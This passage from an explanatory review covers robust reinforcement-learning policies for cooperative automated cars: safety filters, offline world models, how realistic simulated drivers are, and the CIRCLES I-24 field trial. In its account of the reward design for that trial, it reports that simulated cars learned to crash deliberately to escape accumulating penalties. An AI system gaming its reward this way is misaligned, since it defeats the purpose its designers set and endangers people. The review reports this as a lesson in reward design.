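In simulations of a roundabout and an intersection, the filter prevented all the collisions that the policies had caused without it. Other filters allowed collisions, lost their safety guarantee or braked fully far more often. In a test based on recordings of 1,264 human-driven vehicles at a roundabout, the policies with the filter had no collisions, and their median travel time was 14 percent shorter than that of the human drivers.

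However, the guarantee depends on strong assumptions. All the automated vehicles must cooperate, share their positions and routes through messages that arrive reliably and without delay, and move exactly as the filter's model of a car predicts. Human drivers don't meet these assumptions because they don't use the filter or share their routes.

A car-following example shows how much depends on the prediction. Both cars are driving at v = 20 m/s, and the automated car behind reacts after t = 0.1 seconds and brakes at b = 6 m/s². If the driver ahead brakes at B, the automated car avoids a collision only if the gap is at least

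v·t + v²/(2b) − v²/(2B)

If the filter predicts that the driver ahead will brake at no more than 6 m/s², it can keep a gap of two metres. If that driver instead brakes at 9 m/s², roughly the limit for a real car, the automated car needs 13 metres, so it crashes even though the two-metre gap was calculated correctly from the prediction. A filter that allows for the harder braking would keep 13 metres at all times, which is more than the gap between two aggressive drivers. If it also allowed for the car ahead hitting something and stopping dead, it would need 35 metres. A stronger guarantee therefore requires a larger gap, and in dense traffic other drivers may move into it.

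One compromise is to measure how wrong the predictions usually are. *Enforcing Cooperative Safety for Reinforcement Learning-based Mixed-Autonomy Platoon Control* (2024) combines a barrier function with *conformal prediction*, which compares earlier predictions with what drivers actually did and widens each new prediction to cover a chosen share of the errors, such as 95 percent. That coverage is guaranteed only if new drivers behave like the earlier ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (2026) accounts for uncertainty earlier, in the policy itself. It notes that learned policies often treat a predicted intention as certain, and trains the policy to act more cautiously when a nearby driver's intention is unclear.

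Adding a filter after training does not change the policy, so a policy that relies on the filter will keep proposing unsafe actions. Xu and colleagues therefore also use their safety margin during training, first as part of the reward and later as a filter while the policy trains on new maps. The policy then comes to need fewer corrections, and it can train on unfamiliar roads without crashing.

### Learning from stored data

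All of these methods train the policy by trial and error, which is too dangerous on real roads. Offline learning instead uses a fixed set of stored observations and actions. Its main weakness is that the data don't show what would have happened after other actions. The problem is worse for cooperating cars, because the data may include each car's action but not the combination.

Liu, Xie and Xiong (2026), in *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model*, address this with a *world model*, a network that predicts how traffic will change after the automated cars act. They trained seven versions of the model on about a million steps of traffic at a motorway on-ramp, with 15 percent of vehicles automated. The policy then practised inside the model. Where the seven versions disagreed, it received a lower reward:

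pessimistic reward = predicted reward − 0.5 × disagreement

If an unfamiliar action has a predicted reward of 10 and a disagreement of 4, it counts as 8. A familiar action with a predicted reward of 9 and a disagreement of 0.2 counts as 8.9, so the policy prefers it. Practice runs in the model lasted at most five steps and stopped early if the disagreement became too large. Liu and colleagues also trained the model to follow the basic physics of traffic flow, for example that cars do not vanish between one stretch of road and the next.

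| Control | Average travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 145.8 s |
| Offline, no world model | 120.7 s |
| Offline, world model without traffic physics | 122.9 s |
| Offline, world model with traffic physics | 117.0 s |
| Trial and error in the simulator | 107.9 s |

The full method saved about three-quarters as much time as trial and error did. Traffic physics made a clear difference, but the world model itself saved less than four seconds compared with learning directly from the same data and traffic description.

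The stored data came from a simulator, and the policy was tested in the same simulator. The results therefore show that a policy can learn without further trial and error, but not that it would cope with real drivers. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier attempt with real driving data, in which the data's limited coverage led to unsatisfactory control. They leave field data, sensing errors and communication errors to future work.

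Pessimism can also fail when the drivers in the data differ from those on the road. The seven versions make different predictions in situations that are rare in the data, but they may all make the same wrong prediction about unfamiliar drivers. For example, if every driver in the data was patient, all seven will predict that drivers on the road are patient too.

### Choosing between the methods

Because the methods protect against different failures, developers can combine them. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest adding a final stage of adversarial training to their method and occasionally replacing copies of the policy with the imitation network. A filter could still check the resulting policy's actions. The methods' drawbacks can also add up, though, since a policy that has already learned to leave large gaps may slow down further if a cautious filter is added.

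| Method | Protects against | Assumes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied drivers, reward conditioning | Drivers with other styles or priorities | The range in training covers the drivers on the road | Little extra data, but more caution where others would have yielded |
| Human data in self-play | Habits that people do not share | People drive as they do in the recordings | 30 minutes of demonstrations, up to 125 hours of recorded scenes, slower driving, more departures from the road |
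| Adversary without limits | Dangerous manoeuvres | Practice in extreme scenes carries over to real ones | Excessive caution or more crashes in normal traffic |
| Adversary limited to solvable scenes | Emergencies that a good driver could escape | The expert or teacher judges correctly what is solvable | A second policy to build or train, more crashes in emergencies than with the most cautious training, and in one system a third less distance |
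| Worst-case training for sensing errors | Errors up to a chosen size | Errors stay within that size | Refusing gaps that are long enough |
| Delays added to training | Late messages | Delays resemble those in training | Measuring delays on real hardware |
| Safety filter | Collisions that its predictions cover | Other drivers act as predicted, and positions and messages are accurate | Larger gaps, more braking, extra computation at every step |
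| Offline learning with a world model | Crashes during learning, and overconfidence where data are scarce | The data cover the situations and reactions the policy will meet | About a million stored steps, and travel times 8 percent longer than with trial and error |

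## How closely do simulated drivers match real ones?

Almost every method for making a driving policy robust relies on a model of other drivers, either to simulate traffic during training or to predict what a nearby car will do next. The usual model combines the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) with MOBIL, a lane-changing model. It represents a driver who always pays attention and never makes mistakes.

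### What the formulas leave out

Suppose one car follows another at 20 m/s, the front car brakes to a standstill, and the driver behind looks at a phone for 1.5 seconds before braking equally hard. The distracted driver needs 30 metres more to stop than one who reacts instantly, so any shorter gap ends in a collision. The moderate drivers that Valiente and colleagues simulated keep a gap of about 25 metres at this speed and still avoid such crashes, because they never look away. Real drivers also misjudge what they see. Someone turning across traffic may think an oncoming car is slower than it is, whereas the formula that controls the simulated drivers always uses the true speed.

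IDM cars also don't negotiate with other drivers. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, point out that IDM cars, which ignore vehicles in the next lane, often brake too hard once a merging car is in front of them. *nuPlan-R* shows an IDM car keeping to the centre of its lane at a junction and cutting into the tested car's path, where a person would have adjusted the turn slightly to let both cars through.

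People also break rules on purpose, for example by double-parking or rolling through a stop sign. Pedestrians and cyclists are even harder to simulate. Karnchanachari and colleagues left them on their recorded paths in nuPlan because their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". People's behaviour also changes over time, whereas an IDM driver that has waited two minutes to merge behaves exactly like one that has just arrived.

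Formulas for simulated drivers can include some human traits. In *Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles Interacting in a Roundabout*, Ferrarotti, Luca and colleagues (2024) simulated a roundabout in Milan with drivers who have a reaction time and a level of impatience, which makes them more willing to obstruct a car with priority. They adjusted these and five other parameters until the simulated queues were about as long as the real ones. But different drivers can produce similar queues. A driver who reacts slowly but accepts small gaps might hold up traffic about as much as one who reacts quickly but waits for large gaps, even though only the first is likely to crash.

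### Drivers learned from recordings

The alternative is to train a network to predict what recorded drivers did next. One popular model, SMART, works much like a language model. It has a vocabulary of 1,024 short standard movements and learns which is likely to come next, given the road and surrounding traffic. Hagedorn and colleagues trained a small version on 150,000 nuPlan scenes in four days on one graphics processor.

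Learned drivers are more varied than IDM drivers. *nuPlan-R* measures variety by how much the routes of simulated cars differ in length, curvature and end point. Recorded traffic scores 0.988, traffic from the benchmark's learned model 0.987, and IDM traffic 0.841. The learned model also comes much closer to the recorded distribution of times to collision, whereas IDM cars stay further from collisions than recorded cars do.

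A model trained on recordings can learn only what they contain, and crashes and near-crashes are rare in them. nuPlan's recordings also show how people behaved around a human-driven car, so they contain no reactions to a car that leaves unusually long gaps or slows down to let another driver merge.

The way a simulator uses the model can remove even more of the unusual behaviour. To make their tests repeatable, Hagedorn and colleagues always had each car make the movement that SMART rated most likely. If 95 percent of recorded drivers give way in some situation and 5 percent push in, every simulated driver will give way. A policy tested in this traffic would never meet a driver who pushes in, even though the model had learned to give that behaviour some probability.

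Small errors also add up over time. When a simulated car is slightly out of place, it is in a situation that the recordings cover less well, so its next movement is less accurate. In *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), simulated road users left the road 1.3 to 1.9 times as often as recorded ones by the end of eight seconds. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2026) addresses this problem with SMART-R1, a version of SMART refined with reinforcement learning.

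### How the Waymo challenge scores realism

The standard measure of realism comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. A model receives about one second of recorded traffic and must simulate the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. According to *ECoSim* (2026), it does this 32 times for each scene because traffic could plausibly develop in many ways.

The challenge then checks how probable the real outcome was according to those 32 versions. As *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains, it does not compare whole paths but nine separate features, in three groups:

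- **Motion**, such as speed and acceleration.
- **Interaction**, such as the distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and collisions.
- **Map**, such as the distance to the road edge and whether a vehicle leaves the road.

Suppose a quarter of the simulated speeds for a car fall in the same narrow band as its recorded speed. The likelihood p at that moment is then 0.25. The score for a feature averages the logarithms over all T moments:

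feature score = exp((1/T) · Σ log p)

If p is 0.25 half of the time and 0.04 the other half, the feature score is √(0.25 × 0.04) = 0.1. The final score is a weighted average of the feature scores, with extra weight for collisions.

The table's figures for constant speed, SMART-R1 and recorded traffic come from the 2025 challenge, as listed in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents*.

| Simulated traffic | Realism score |
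|---|---|
| Everyone keeps a constant speed and direction | 0.40 |
| IDM | 0.62 |
| Gigaflow's self-play policy | 0.62 |
| Self-play by Cornelisse and colleagues, no human data | 0.68 |
| The same with human data | 0.725 |
| SMART, small versions | 0.755–0.76 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.786 |
| The recorded traffic itself | 0.833 |

On this scale, Gigaflow is about halfway from constant speed to recorded traffic, and SMART-R1 is nine-tenths of the way. The comparison is only approximate, because the weights have changed between years and the 2025 version added a measure for running red lights (*RLFTSim*, 2026). Still, a gap of 0.17 is large compared with the differences among the leading models. The gap is unsurprising, since Gigaflow was not rewarded in training for resembling people.

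Cornelisse and colleagues found that the self-play policy they trained without human data differed from real drivers mainly in how it moved and interacted. It scored 0.22 for motion, about the same as cars that never change speed, while recorded traffic scores 0.56.

The overall score also doesn't show which aspects of driving a model simulates realistically. Hagedorn and colleagues break down the 2024 results for IDM and SMART into motion, interaction and map scores. Both models score 0.48 for motion. SMART scores higher for interaction (0.80 to 0.72) and for the map (0.86 to 0.56), so most of its advantage comes from where cars are on the road rather than how they respond to each other. Interaction scores matter more than map scores for testing a cooperative policy.

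### Reacting to a car that leaves the script

The challenge has another weakness for anyone testing a driving policy. The model under evaluation controls every vehicle, including the one a policy would normally drive, so it can coordinate them all and never has to respond to a car it does not control.

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests how simulated drivers respond when a car departs from its recorded path. In 2,636 nuPlan scenes, the researchers replaced the car's path with another drivable one, such as a lane change, a different turn or a sudden slowdown. They chose paths that would force the surrounding drivers to react. If those drivers repeat their recorded movements, at least one of them collides with the car in 83 percent of the scenes. A driver model passes if its vehicles avoid the car without leaving the road, hitting each other or moving in physically impossible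 ways.

This comes much closer to what a policy needs from its simulated surroundings. But the test measures whether drivers react safely rather than whether they react like humans. A model in which everyone brakes perfectly would do very well, although some real drivers would brake late or sound the horn and keep going. The car's new path is also fixed in advance, so the car cannot adjust to how other drivers react.

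### The seconds before a crash

Even a perfect realism score would be little evidence that a model simulates crashes accurately. At 40 km/h, a car covers 89 metres in an eight-second clip. If American drivers travel about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, a given car crashes in only about one in nine million such clips. A model could therefore reproduce everyday driving exactly but omit every lapse of attention, and its score would barely drop. Testing a driving policy in that model's traffic would make the policy look safer than it is, because no inattentive driver would ever hit its car from behind.

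The data are too noisy to show directly how closely simulated drivers match real ones. In *nuPlan-R*, replayed recordings show a collision rate of 0.40 percent among the surrounding vehicles. Nearly all of these collisions must be errors in the recorded positions or sizes, because real crashes are thousands of times rarer. The learned model's rate of 0.44 percent is therefore close to the rate of errors in the recordings, not the rate at which people crash.

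A model can also score well on realism and still crash too often. Cornelisse and colleagues found that a small version of SMART, trained on 52 days of human driving, had the highest realism score in their comparison but collided more often than their self-play policies. A policy tested among such simulated drivers would have to avoid crashes that human drivers would not have caused.

Waymo (2026) takes a different approach and models how people respond to danger. It describes ReD (Reference Driver), a virtual driver that Waymo developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep surprise low. It holds beliefs about what other road users intend and updates them as the situation develops. When events depart from its predictions, surprise builds up, and ReD chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. An earlier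 Waymo model, NIEON, mainly predicted *when* an attentive person would react, while ReD also predicts what the person would do, including slowing down early to stay out of a conflict.

Waymo uses ReD, a virtual driver, as a benchmark by putting it in the same conflict as Waymo's own software and comparing how well they avoid a crash. The comparison is fully automatic, so it could cover thousands of scenarios. Researchers can use the code for non-commercial purposes. Waymo's announcement contains no figures on how closely ReD matches human drivers.

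ReD represents a "careful, competent" driver rather than a typical one. This suits a safety benchmark, since few people would accept an automated car that is only as good as a distracted driver. But ReD is unsuitable as the only model for surrounding traffic, because careless drivers cause much of the trouble there. Waymo says the approach can be extended to other kinds of road-user behaviour.

### The same planners in different traffic

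Planners' scores depend on which driver model controls the other cars. Hagedorn and colleagues tested 13 planners and a replay of the human drive, first among IDM cars and then among SMART cars. On val14, the standard set of nuPlan scenes, almost every score was lower with SMART, typically by two to five points. Planners trained to imitate people lost 5.2 points on average, and purely rule-based ones lost 2.

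The planners' ranking hardly changed, though. PDM-Closed, the hand-written planner, and CaRL, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, tied at 93 among IDM cars and scored 89 and 90 respectively among SMART cars. Differences this small can easily have other causes. The *CaRL* paper reports 90.6 for the policy among IDM cars, so two tests of nominally the same method differ by nearly as much as the policy's score fell when the traffic changed.

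*nuPlan-R* ran a similar experiment with a different learned model. Both studies used Test14-hard, a set of difficult scenes. Their scores agree closely when IDM controls the surrounding cars, but not when a learned model does.

| Planner | IDM cars, Hagedorn and colleagues | SMART cars, Hagedorn and colleagues | IDM cars, *nuPlan-R* | Learned cars, *nuPlan-R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drive, replayed | 69 | 64 | 69 | 86 |
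| IDM as planner | 62 | 55 | 62 | 57 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 76 | 74 | 75 | 67 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 59 | 58 | 60 | 73 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68 | 63 | 69 | 76 |
| *CaRL* (reinforcement learning) | 85 | 82 | – | – |

PDM-Closed beats Diffusion Planner by 11 points among cars controlled by SMART, but loses to it by 9 in *nuPlan-R*. Either study alone could give readers the wrong idea of which planner handles realistic traffic better.

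The replayed human drive gains 17 points in *nuPlan-R*, which suggests that the traffic there stays close to the recording. Only the cars that interact most with the tested car use the learned model, and all the others repeat their recorded movements. Such traffic favours a planner that drives as the recorded person did, which is what imitation teaches. SMART cars can depart from the recording, so the original drive no longer fits the traffic around it. This explanation is an inference, and it doesn't show which traffic is closer to reality. The two studies do show that "learned, reactive traffic" can refer to different test conditions.

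The results for *CaRL* matter most here because it learned by reinforcement learning among IDM cars. When SMART cars replaced them, its score fell by only three points on each set of scenes, so it had not come to depend heavily on IDM. It leads PDM-Closed by one point on val14 and by eight on the difficult scenes, but the larger lead is less impressive because the designers of that set picked the scenes in which PDM-Closed had done worst.

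In dense traffic, *CaRL* did much worse at lane changes when the surrounding cars were simulated with SMART, which makes them respond to a car in the next lane. Hagedorn and colleagues tested this in 30 InterPlan scenes, ten at each of three traffic densities. With SMART cars, *CaRL* scored 6 and 11 points higher at low and medium density, but at high density it fell from 66 to 29, while PDM-Closed fell from 62 to 46. They conclude that learned planners fail abruptly at their limits and rule-based ones more gently, often by not changing lanes at all. This is plausible, but with only ten scenes at high density, *CaRL*'s drop is equivalent to losing the full score in about four of them, and Diffusion Planner, another learned planner, improved from 16 to 27.

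### People at the wheel

Ferrarotti and colleagues trained a policy to get cars through their Milan roundabout quickly and with low emissions. In tests with no real people, simulated human drivers took an average of 17.9 seconds to cross when there were no automated cars, 17.0 seconds when half the cars were automated, and 16.4 seconds when 90 percent were.

They then asked ten people aged 22 to 33, none of whom had used a driving simulator before, to drive through the roundabout in a moving cockpit. Each person drove in traffic with 20 percent automated cars and in traffic with 80 percent, then answered three questions.

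| Question | 80% automated | 20% automated | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which traffic was smoother? | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Which felt safer? | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Which did you prefer overall? | 7 | 3 | 0 |

Only the answers on safety point clearly in one direction, and even there, ten people choosing by coin toss would split 8 to 2 or more unevenly about 11 percent of the time. The questions were also about how the traffic felt, so the answers can't show whether the policy coped with the participants' driving. Because only one person drove among the simulated cars, most of the drivers around the policy still followed a formula.

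In *Investigating the Effects of Cooperative Driving for CAVs in Different Driving Scenarios*, Wang, Yue and Abdel-Aty (2022) recruited 12 people to drive in a University of Central Florida simulator that lets several drivers share the same traffic. They drove in groups of three through a junction without traffic lights. A program calculated when each car should arrive and gave its driver a target speed.

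When only guided drivers were on the road, they took an average of 12.1 seconds to reach the junction, compared with 10.9 seconds for simulated automated cars under the same program. The people's times also varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.7 seconds compared with 0.6. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, reached an average peak above 40 m/s³ in every condition, while the suggested limit for comfort is 18 m/s³.

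Guidance helped much less when most other cars were unguided. Guided drivers took 35.3 seconds when up to a quarter of the cars were guided, because they got stuck behind the others, and 13.5 seconds when more than three-quarters were. Wang and colleagues compare these times with 41.4 seconds for ordinary traffic, but that traffic had simulated drivers who stopped at stop signs. The time saved therefore includes both the effect of guidance and any difference between real and simulated drivers.

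In a further experiment, 20 people tried three ways of displaying the advice. The program was designed to keep cars' arrivals at least three seconds apart. On the last stretch before the junction, drivers were on average 0.9 seconds off their recommended arrival time, almost a third of that separation. With the least successful display, in mixed traffic that required large speed changes, they were off by 4.8 seconds, more than the full separation. A simulation in which every driver follows the advice exactly would not include these errors.

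Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a cooperative policy for cars leaving a motorway. It was faster and safer than their baseline, but they tested it only in simulation, with six cars and no people.

### Drivers who adapt to automated cars

People may also drive differently when they know a nearby car is automated. Ferrarotti and colleagues review several experiments on this. In a field test with 18 drivers, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) found that when people could recognise the other car as automated, they accepted smaller gaps and pulled in closer in front of it after overtaking. In a simulator study with 95 drivers, Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022) found that the gaps drivers accepted at a T-junction depended on whether they could recognise the automated cars and on how those cars drove.

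Drivers' adaptation to automated cars can also help. Mahdinia and colleagues (2021) analysed a field experiment in which nine drivers drove more smoothly behind an automated car than behind a human-driven one. Policies for damping stop-and-go waves rely on this effect.

The smaller gaps may mean that people are taking advantage of a cautious machine, but drivers may also accept them because an automated car seems more predictable. If people only trust the car more, their behaviour should stabilise, whereas if they have learned that it always gives way, they have a reason to keep trying smaller gaps.

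Suppose a cooperative car drives at 20 m/s with a time gap of 1.5 seconds, and drops back to restore that gap whenever someone cuts in. Each cut-in sets it back 35 metres (30 for the gap and five for the other car), which takes 1.75 seconds to cover. With one cut-in every five kilometres, its journey takes 0.7 percent longer. With two per kilometre, it takes 7 percent longer, and the traffic behind slows down too. If the policy learned to yield where cut-ins were rare, the benefit to others may have justified the small delay. But other drivers could respond to its yielding by cutting in more often, which would create traffic it wasn't trained for.

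Training assumes that human drivers will react the same way when the driving policy changes. Retraining on traffic recorded after the self-driving cars are deployed would help, but those recordings would show how people react to the old policy. People might develop different habits around a new policy that yields less often.

Testing whether people learn to exploit a policy trained to yield would require the same people to meet that policy many times, since nobody can learn how a car behaves from one encounter. The 20 drivers in Florida each passed the junction 36 times, which might have been enough. But the cars they met followed scripted rules or the guidance program's instructions, so the experiment could not answer this question.

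## What has happened when learned policies left the simulator?

Researchers have run learned cooperative policies on miniature cars and, in November 2022, on about 100 full-size cars in rush-hour traffic near Nashville, Tennessee. The Nashville trial showed that a policy trained in a simple one-lane simulator can control the speed of real cars on a busy motorway. The evidence that the policy calmed traffic or saved fuel is weaker.

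### Miniature cities

Full-scale trials are so expensive that some researchers use robotic cars in a scaled-down city instead, as *Demonstration of a Time-Efficient Mobility System Using a Scaled Smart City* explains. *Simulation to Scaled City* (2018) moved a learned policy into such a city. According to Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, the policy trained at a simulated roundabout with a little artificial noise in the vehicles' sensing, then ran on the miniature roads without further training.

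A policy trained with noise learns to leave a margin, because a gap that looks just large enough sometimes turns out to be too small.

*Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer* (2019) used adversarial learning to transfer driving policies from simulation to real vehicles. An adversary searches for the most harmful disturbances, such as several errors in a row in the same direction, which random noise rarely produces. A city of robotic cars exposes a policy to real motors, delays and measurement errors, but not to human drivers.

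### Training on recordings of one motorway

The CIRCLES consortium, which includes four American universities, ran the Nashville trial with Nissan and the Tennessee transport department. Its members first drove a car along 14.5 km of the I-24 motorway and recorded its speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between the two.

Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a one-lane simulator from these recordings. The first car repeats a recorded drive, an automated car follows it, and 24 cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) follow the automated car. Below 18 m/s, the IDM cars amplify any braking ahead of them, so waves grow unless the automated car absorbs them. The policy trained on four recordings with many waves, cut into 50-second pieces, and training took about six hours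 on 90 processors. Every second, the policy received

reward = −0.06·F − 0.02·a² − 0.6·L − 0.005·(s/v)

F is the average rate at which the automated car and its 24 followers burn fuel, and a is the automated car's acceleration. L is 1 if the gap ahead is outside an allowed range and 0 otherwise. The last term penalises a long time gap, which is the gap s divided by the speed v.

The consortium arrived at a reward of this kind by trial and error. The first version Jang and colleagues describe penalized only the car's own fuel use and acceleration. Because these penalties added up every second, the simulated cars learned to crash to end them. They also left huge gaps. The second version added a bonus for each step and a penalty for gaps outside the range, but the cars still crashed. The crashes stopped with the third version, which also counted the followers' fuel use and used a longer time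 horizon. The policy then always kept the largest gap allowed, so the fourth version added a small penalty for the gap itself.

### Drivers who fill the gaps

On a motorway, other drivers can move into the space that the automated car needs to absorb a wave. Lichtlé and colleagues therefore added cut-ins to some of their tests, though not to the training. The probability that a car cuts in at each step depends on the gap and the speed of the car in front, and was fitted to data from I-24. The table gives the rise in miles per gallon for all 200 simulated vehicles on recordings that the policy had not trained on.

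| Recording | 4% automated, no cut-ins | 4% automated, cut-ins | 10% automated, no cut-ins | 10% automated, cut-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mostly free-flowing) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| 5 (sharp changes of speed) | 17.1% | 8.4% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
| 6 (many waves) | 20.0% | 15.4% | 29.0% | 18.6% |
| Average of all six | 11.1% | 9.2% | 16.6% | 13.8% |

Cut-ins reduced the average gain by about a sixth. They halved the gain on recording 5 with 4 percent automated cars, but increased it on the calmest recording. The large gaps also reduced throughput, by 5 percent on recording 6 with cut-ins and 4 percent automated cars. Throughput was higher with cut-ins than without because the cars that moved in used some of the empty road.

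These figures overstate the fuel saved, because a car that goes 15.4 percent farther on a gallon uses only 13.3 percent less fuel for the same trip. The cut-in model also assumes that drivers respond to a gap in front of the automated car as they would to any other gap, but their behavior may change if they learn that the car always makes room.

### Control through the cruise-control settings

The policy in these simulations sets the car's acceleration directly, but most of the cars in the trial did not allow that. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists three models in the fleet: the Nissan Rogue, the Cadillac XT5 and the Toyota RAV4. Only the Toyota accepted acceleration commands. On the other two, the researchers could change only the settings of the adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows for a car in front.

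Jang and colleagues therefore trained a new policy with two outputs. One is the speed setting, the highest speed the cruise control will drive at. The other is the gap setting, which can be one, two or three bars. These correspond to gaps of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds, or 24, 30 and 40 metres at 20 m/s. The policy can still open a larger gap by choosing a speed below that of the car in front.

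With this arrangement, the manufacturer's own safety functions still control how the car follows the one ahead, and it works on many car models. But the policy has less control and less information. It receives its own car's speed and recent accelerations, the current settings, and whether there is a vehicle within about 80 metres, but not that vehicle's distance or speed.

It depends on a central "speed planner" for information about the road ahead. This program sends each car a target speed over the mobile network. It combines the cars' own reports with commercial data on average speeds, which cover segments about half a mile long. Lee and colleagues put the delay in the commercial data at three to five minutes, and sometimes up to ten. A stop-and-go wave travelling backwards at about 15 km/h moves 750 metres in three minutes, so it may have left the segment by the time the data arrive.

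Lichtlé and colleagues found that their acceleration policy still worked without the planner. On recording 6, with 4 percent automated cars and no cut-ins, its gain fell only from 20.0 percent with the planner to 16.9 percent without it. But that policy received the speed and distance of the car in front, which the policy on the Nissans did not, so a planner failure probably mattered more on the Nissans.

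The final controller combined two networks. One worked well in stop-and-go waves but slowed free-flowing traffic by 28 to 34 percent in simulation, so the other took over above 60 mph. With 4 percent of vehicles automated, the combination reduced fuel use in simulated stop-and-go waves by 17 to 23 percent, depending on the version of the planner. The saving was about 3 percent in a bottleneck and zero in free-flowing traffic. Each of these tests used a single traffic scenario, and the team used the results to help choose the controller, so they likely overstate its performance somewhat.

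After test drives on the road, the team also limited the speed setting in response to drivers' comments. The setting had to be between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and always between 20 and 73 mph. Because it is only an upper limit on the car's speed, it had no effect when the car ahead was moving at less than 20 mph, and the policy could then change only the gap.

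### Five mornings on I-24

About 170 people attended the training session, and up to 100 of them were on the road at once, generally between 6:30 and 9:30 a.m. They steered while the policy adjusted the cruise control. They drove in a loop and used the policy only when heading towards Nashville, the direction of the morning jam. Jang and colleagues give a log of the week.

| Day | Cars with the learned policy | Problems |
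|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5, with more than 80 others on ordinary cruise control | Slow response to new settings, only default values from the planner, an unreliable check for westbound travel, a speed setting of 59 mph at a full stop |
| Tuesday | 8, with the main fleet off the road because of bad weather | None listed |
| Wednesday | More than 80, plus 10 with a trial version | Planner offline for about 10 minutes, some eastbound cars classed as westbound |
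| Thursday | More than 80, plus 10 with a trial version | Planner slow or not responding |
| Friday | 100 | None listed |

None of these faults came from the policy's training. The classification error occurred because the software checked whether a car's latitude was rising, and small GPS errors made this check unreliable when the car stood still in a jam. The team replaced it with a check that compared the car's last ten positions with a map. A simulator that starts every car in the right place and delivers every message would not have revealed such problems.

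### Did the cars smooth the traffic?

A roadside system called I-24 MOTION filmed 4.2 miles of the motorway with 276 cameras. Software turned the video into about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning, most of them fragments lasting less than 20 seconds. About 1 percent of the data points belong to the consortium's cars. Hayat and colleagues had expected a share of 1 to 3 percent, so the cars probably made up a smaller share of traffic than the 4 percent in the simulations.

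There is no record of how traffic would have flowed on those mornings without the experimental cars, and Jang and colleagues judged that traffic differed too much between days to compare days directly. Instead, they sorted vehicles by distance from the nearest controlled car ahead, using data from 7 to 9 a.m. on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. If the controlled cars calm traffic, vehicles just behind one should drive more evenly than vehicles farther back.

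Speed variation and estimated fuel use were lowest close behind a controlled car and rose steadily with distance. Jang and colleagues also plotted each vehicle's speed against its acceleration in slower traffic on Friday between 7 and 8 a.m., and measured the spread of the points by the determinant of their covariance matrix. The determinant was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a controlled car and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 metres behind. The area of an ellipse around the points is proportional to the square root of the determinant, so it was about 16 percent smaller for the closer group.

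Several things could produce this pattern without any smoothing, most importantly traffic density. Suppose one car in 50 in a lane is a controlled car. If vehicles are 20 metres apart, as in a jam, the controlled cars are a kilometre apart, and 30 percent of vehicles are within 300 metres behind one. If vehicles are 60 metres apart, as in flowing traffic, only 10 percent are. The group close behind controlled cars therefore contains more vehicles from jams, which drive slowly whatever the controlled car does. This affects the Friday comparison less because it leaves out speeds above 23 m/s, but that comparison covers only one hour.

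Average speed was lower close behind the controlled cars, which Jang and colleagues attribute to the cars' need to slow down to open gaps. The lower speed also makes the fuel result hard to interpret, because they estimate fuel per second rather than per kilometre, and slower traffic can burn less fuel each second without using less over the whole trip. For example, a car that burns 0.80 grams a second at 10 m/s uses 80 grams per kilometre, while one that burns 0.90 grams a second at 12 m/s uses 75.

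A useful check would be to sort Monday's traffic the same way, by distance from the cars on ordinary cruise control. If speed and fuel use rose with distance then too, traffic density or cruise control in general would be the more likely cause. The three-day data also include Thursday, when the planner often failed, and including that day could have hidden part of a real effect.

The measurements also have problems. *I-24 MOTION* (2023) reports that construction of the camera system finished in November 2022, the month of the trial, and calls the processing software "far from final". *Virtual trajectories for I-24 MOTION* (2023) says energy modelling is particularly difficult with such noisy tracks. In the consortium's fuel model, fuel use rises more and more steeply with acceleration, so random errors in acceleration raise the estimate on average. These errors may be larger in some kinds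 of traffic than in others, which would bias the comparison.

Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say further analysis could change them. The trial appears consistent with a modest calming effect over a few hundred metres. It does not provide a reliable figure for fuel saved, and the savings of 17 to 23 percent come only from simulation.

The clearest sign of smoothing in the same trial came from a hand-designed controller, which Hayat and colleagues ran on a single Toyota on the Wednesday. Over 1.4 km, the variance of speeds behind the car was half that of the traffic in front of it. The effect was strongest 200 to 400 metres back, and waves began to reappear after about 600 metres. Comparing traffic in front of and behind the same car avoids much of the density problem, but one car on one morning is a small sample. According to an early statement from Vanderbilt University's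 *Real World Research* (2023), one equipped car could influence up to 20 others, which would fit a range of 600 metres if vehicles were about 30 metres apart.

*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes another learned system on this motorway, which sets the speed limits displayed to drivers. It needs no special equipment in the cars, but its effect depends on whether drivers obey the signs.

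### Brakes, tyres and lost signals

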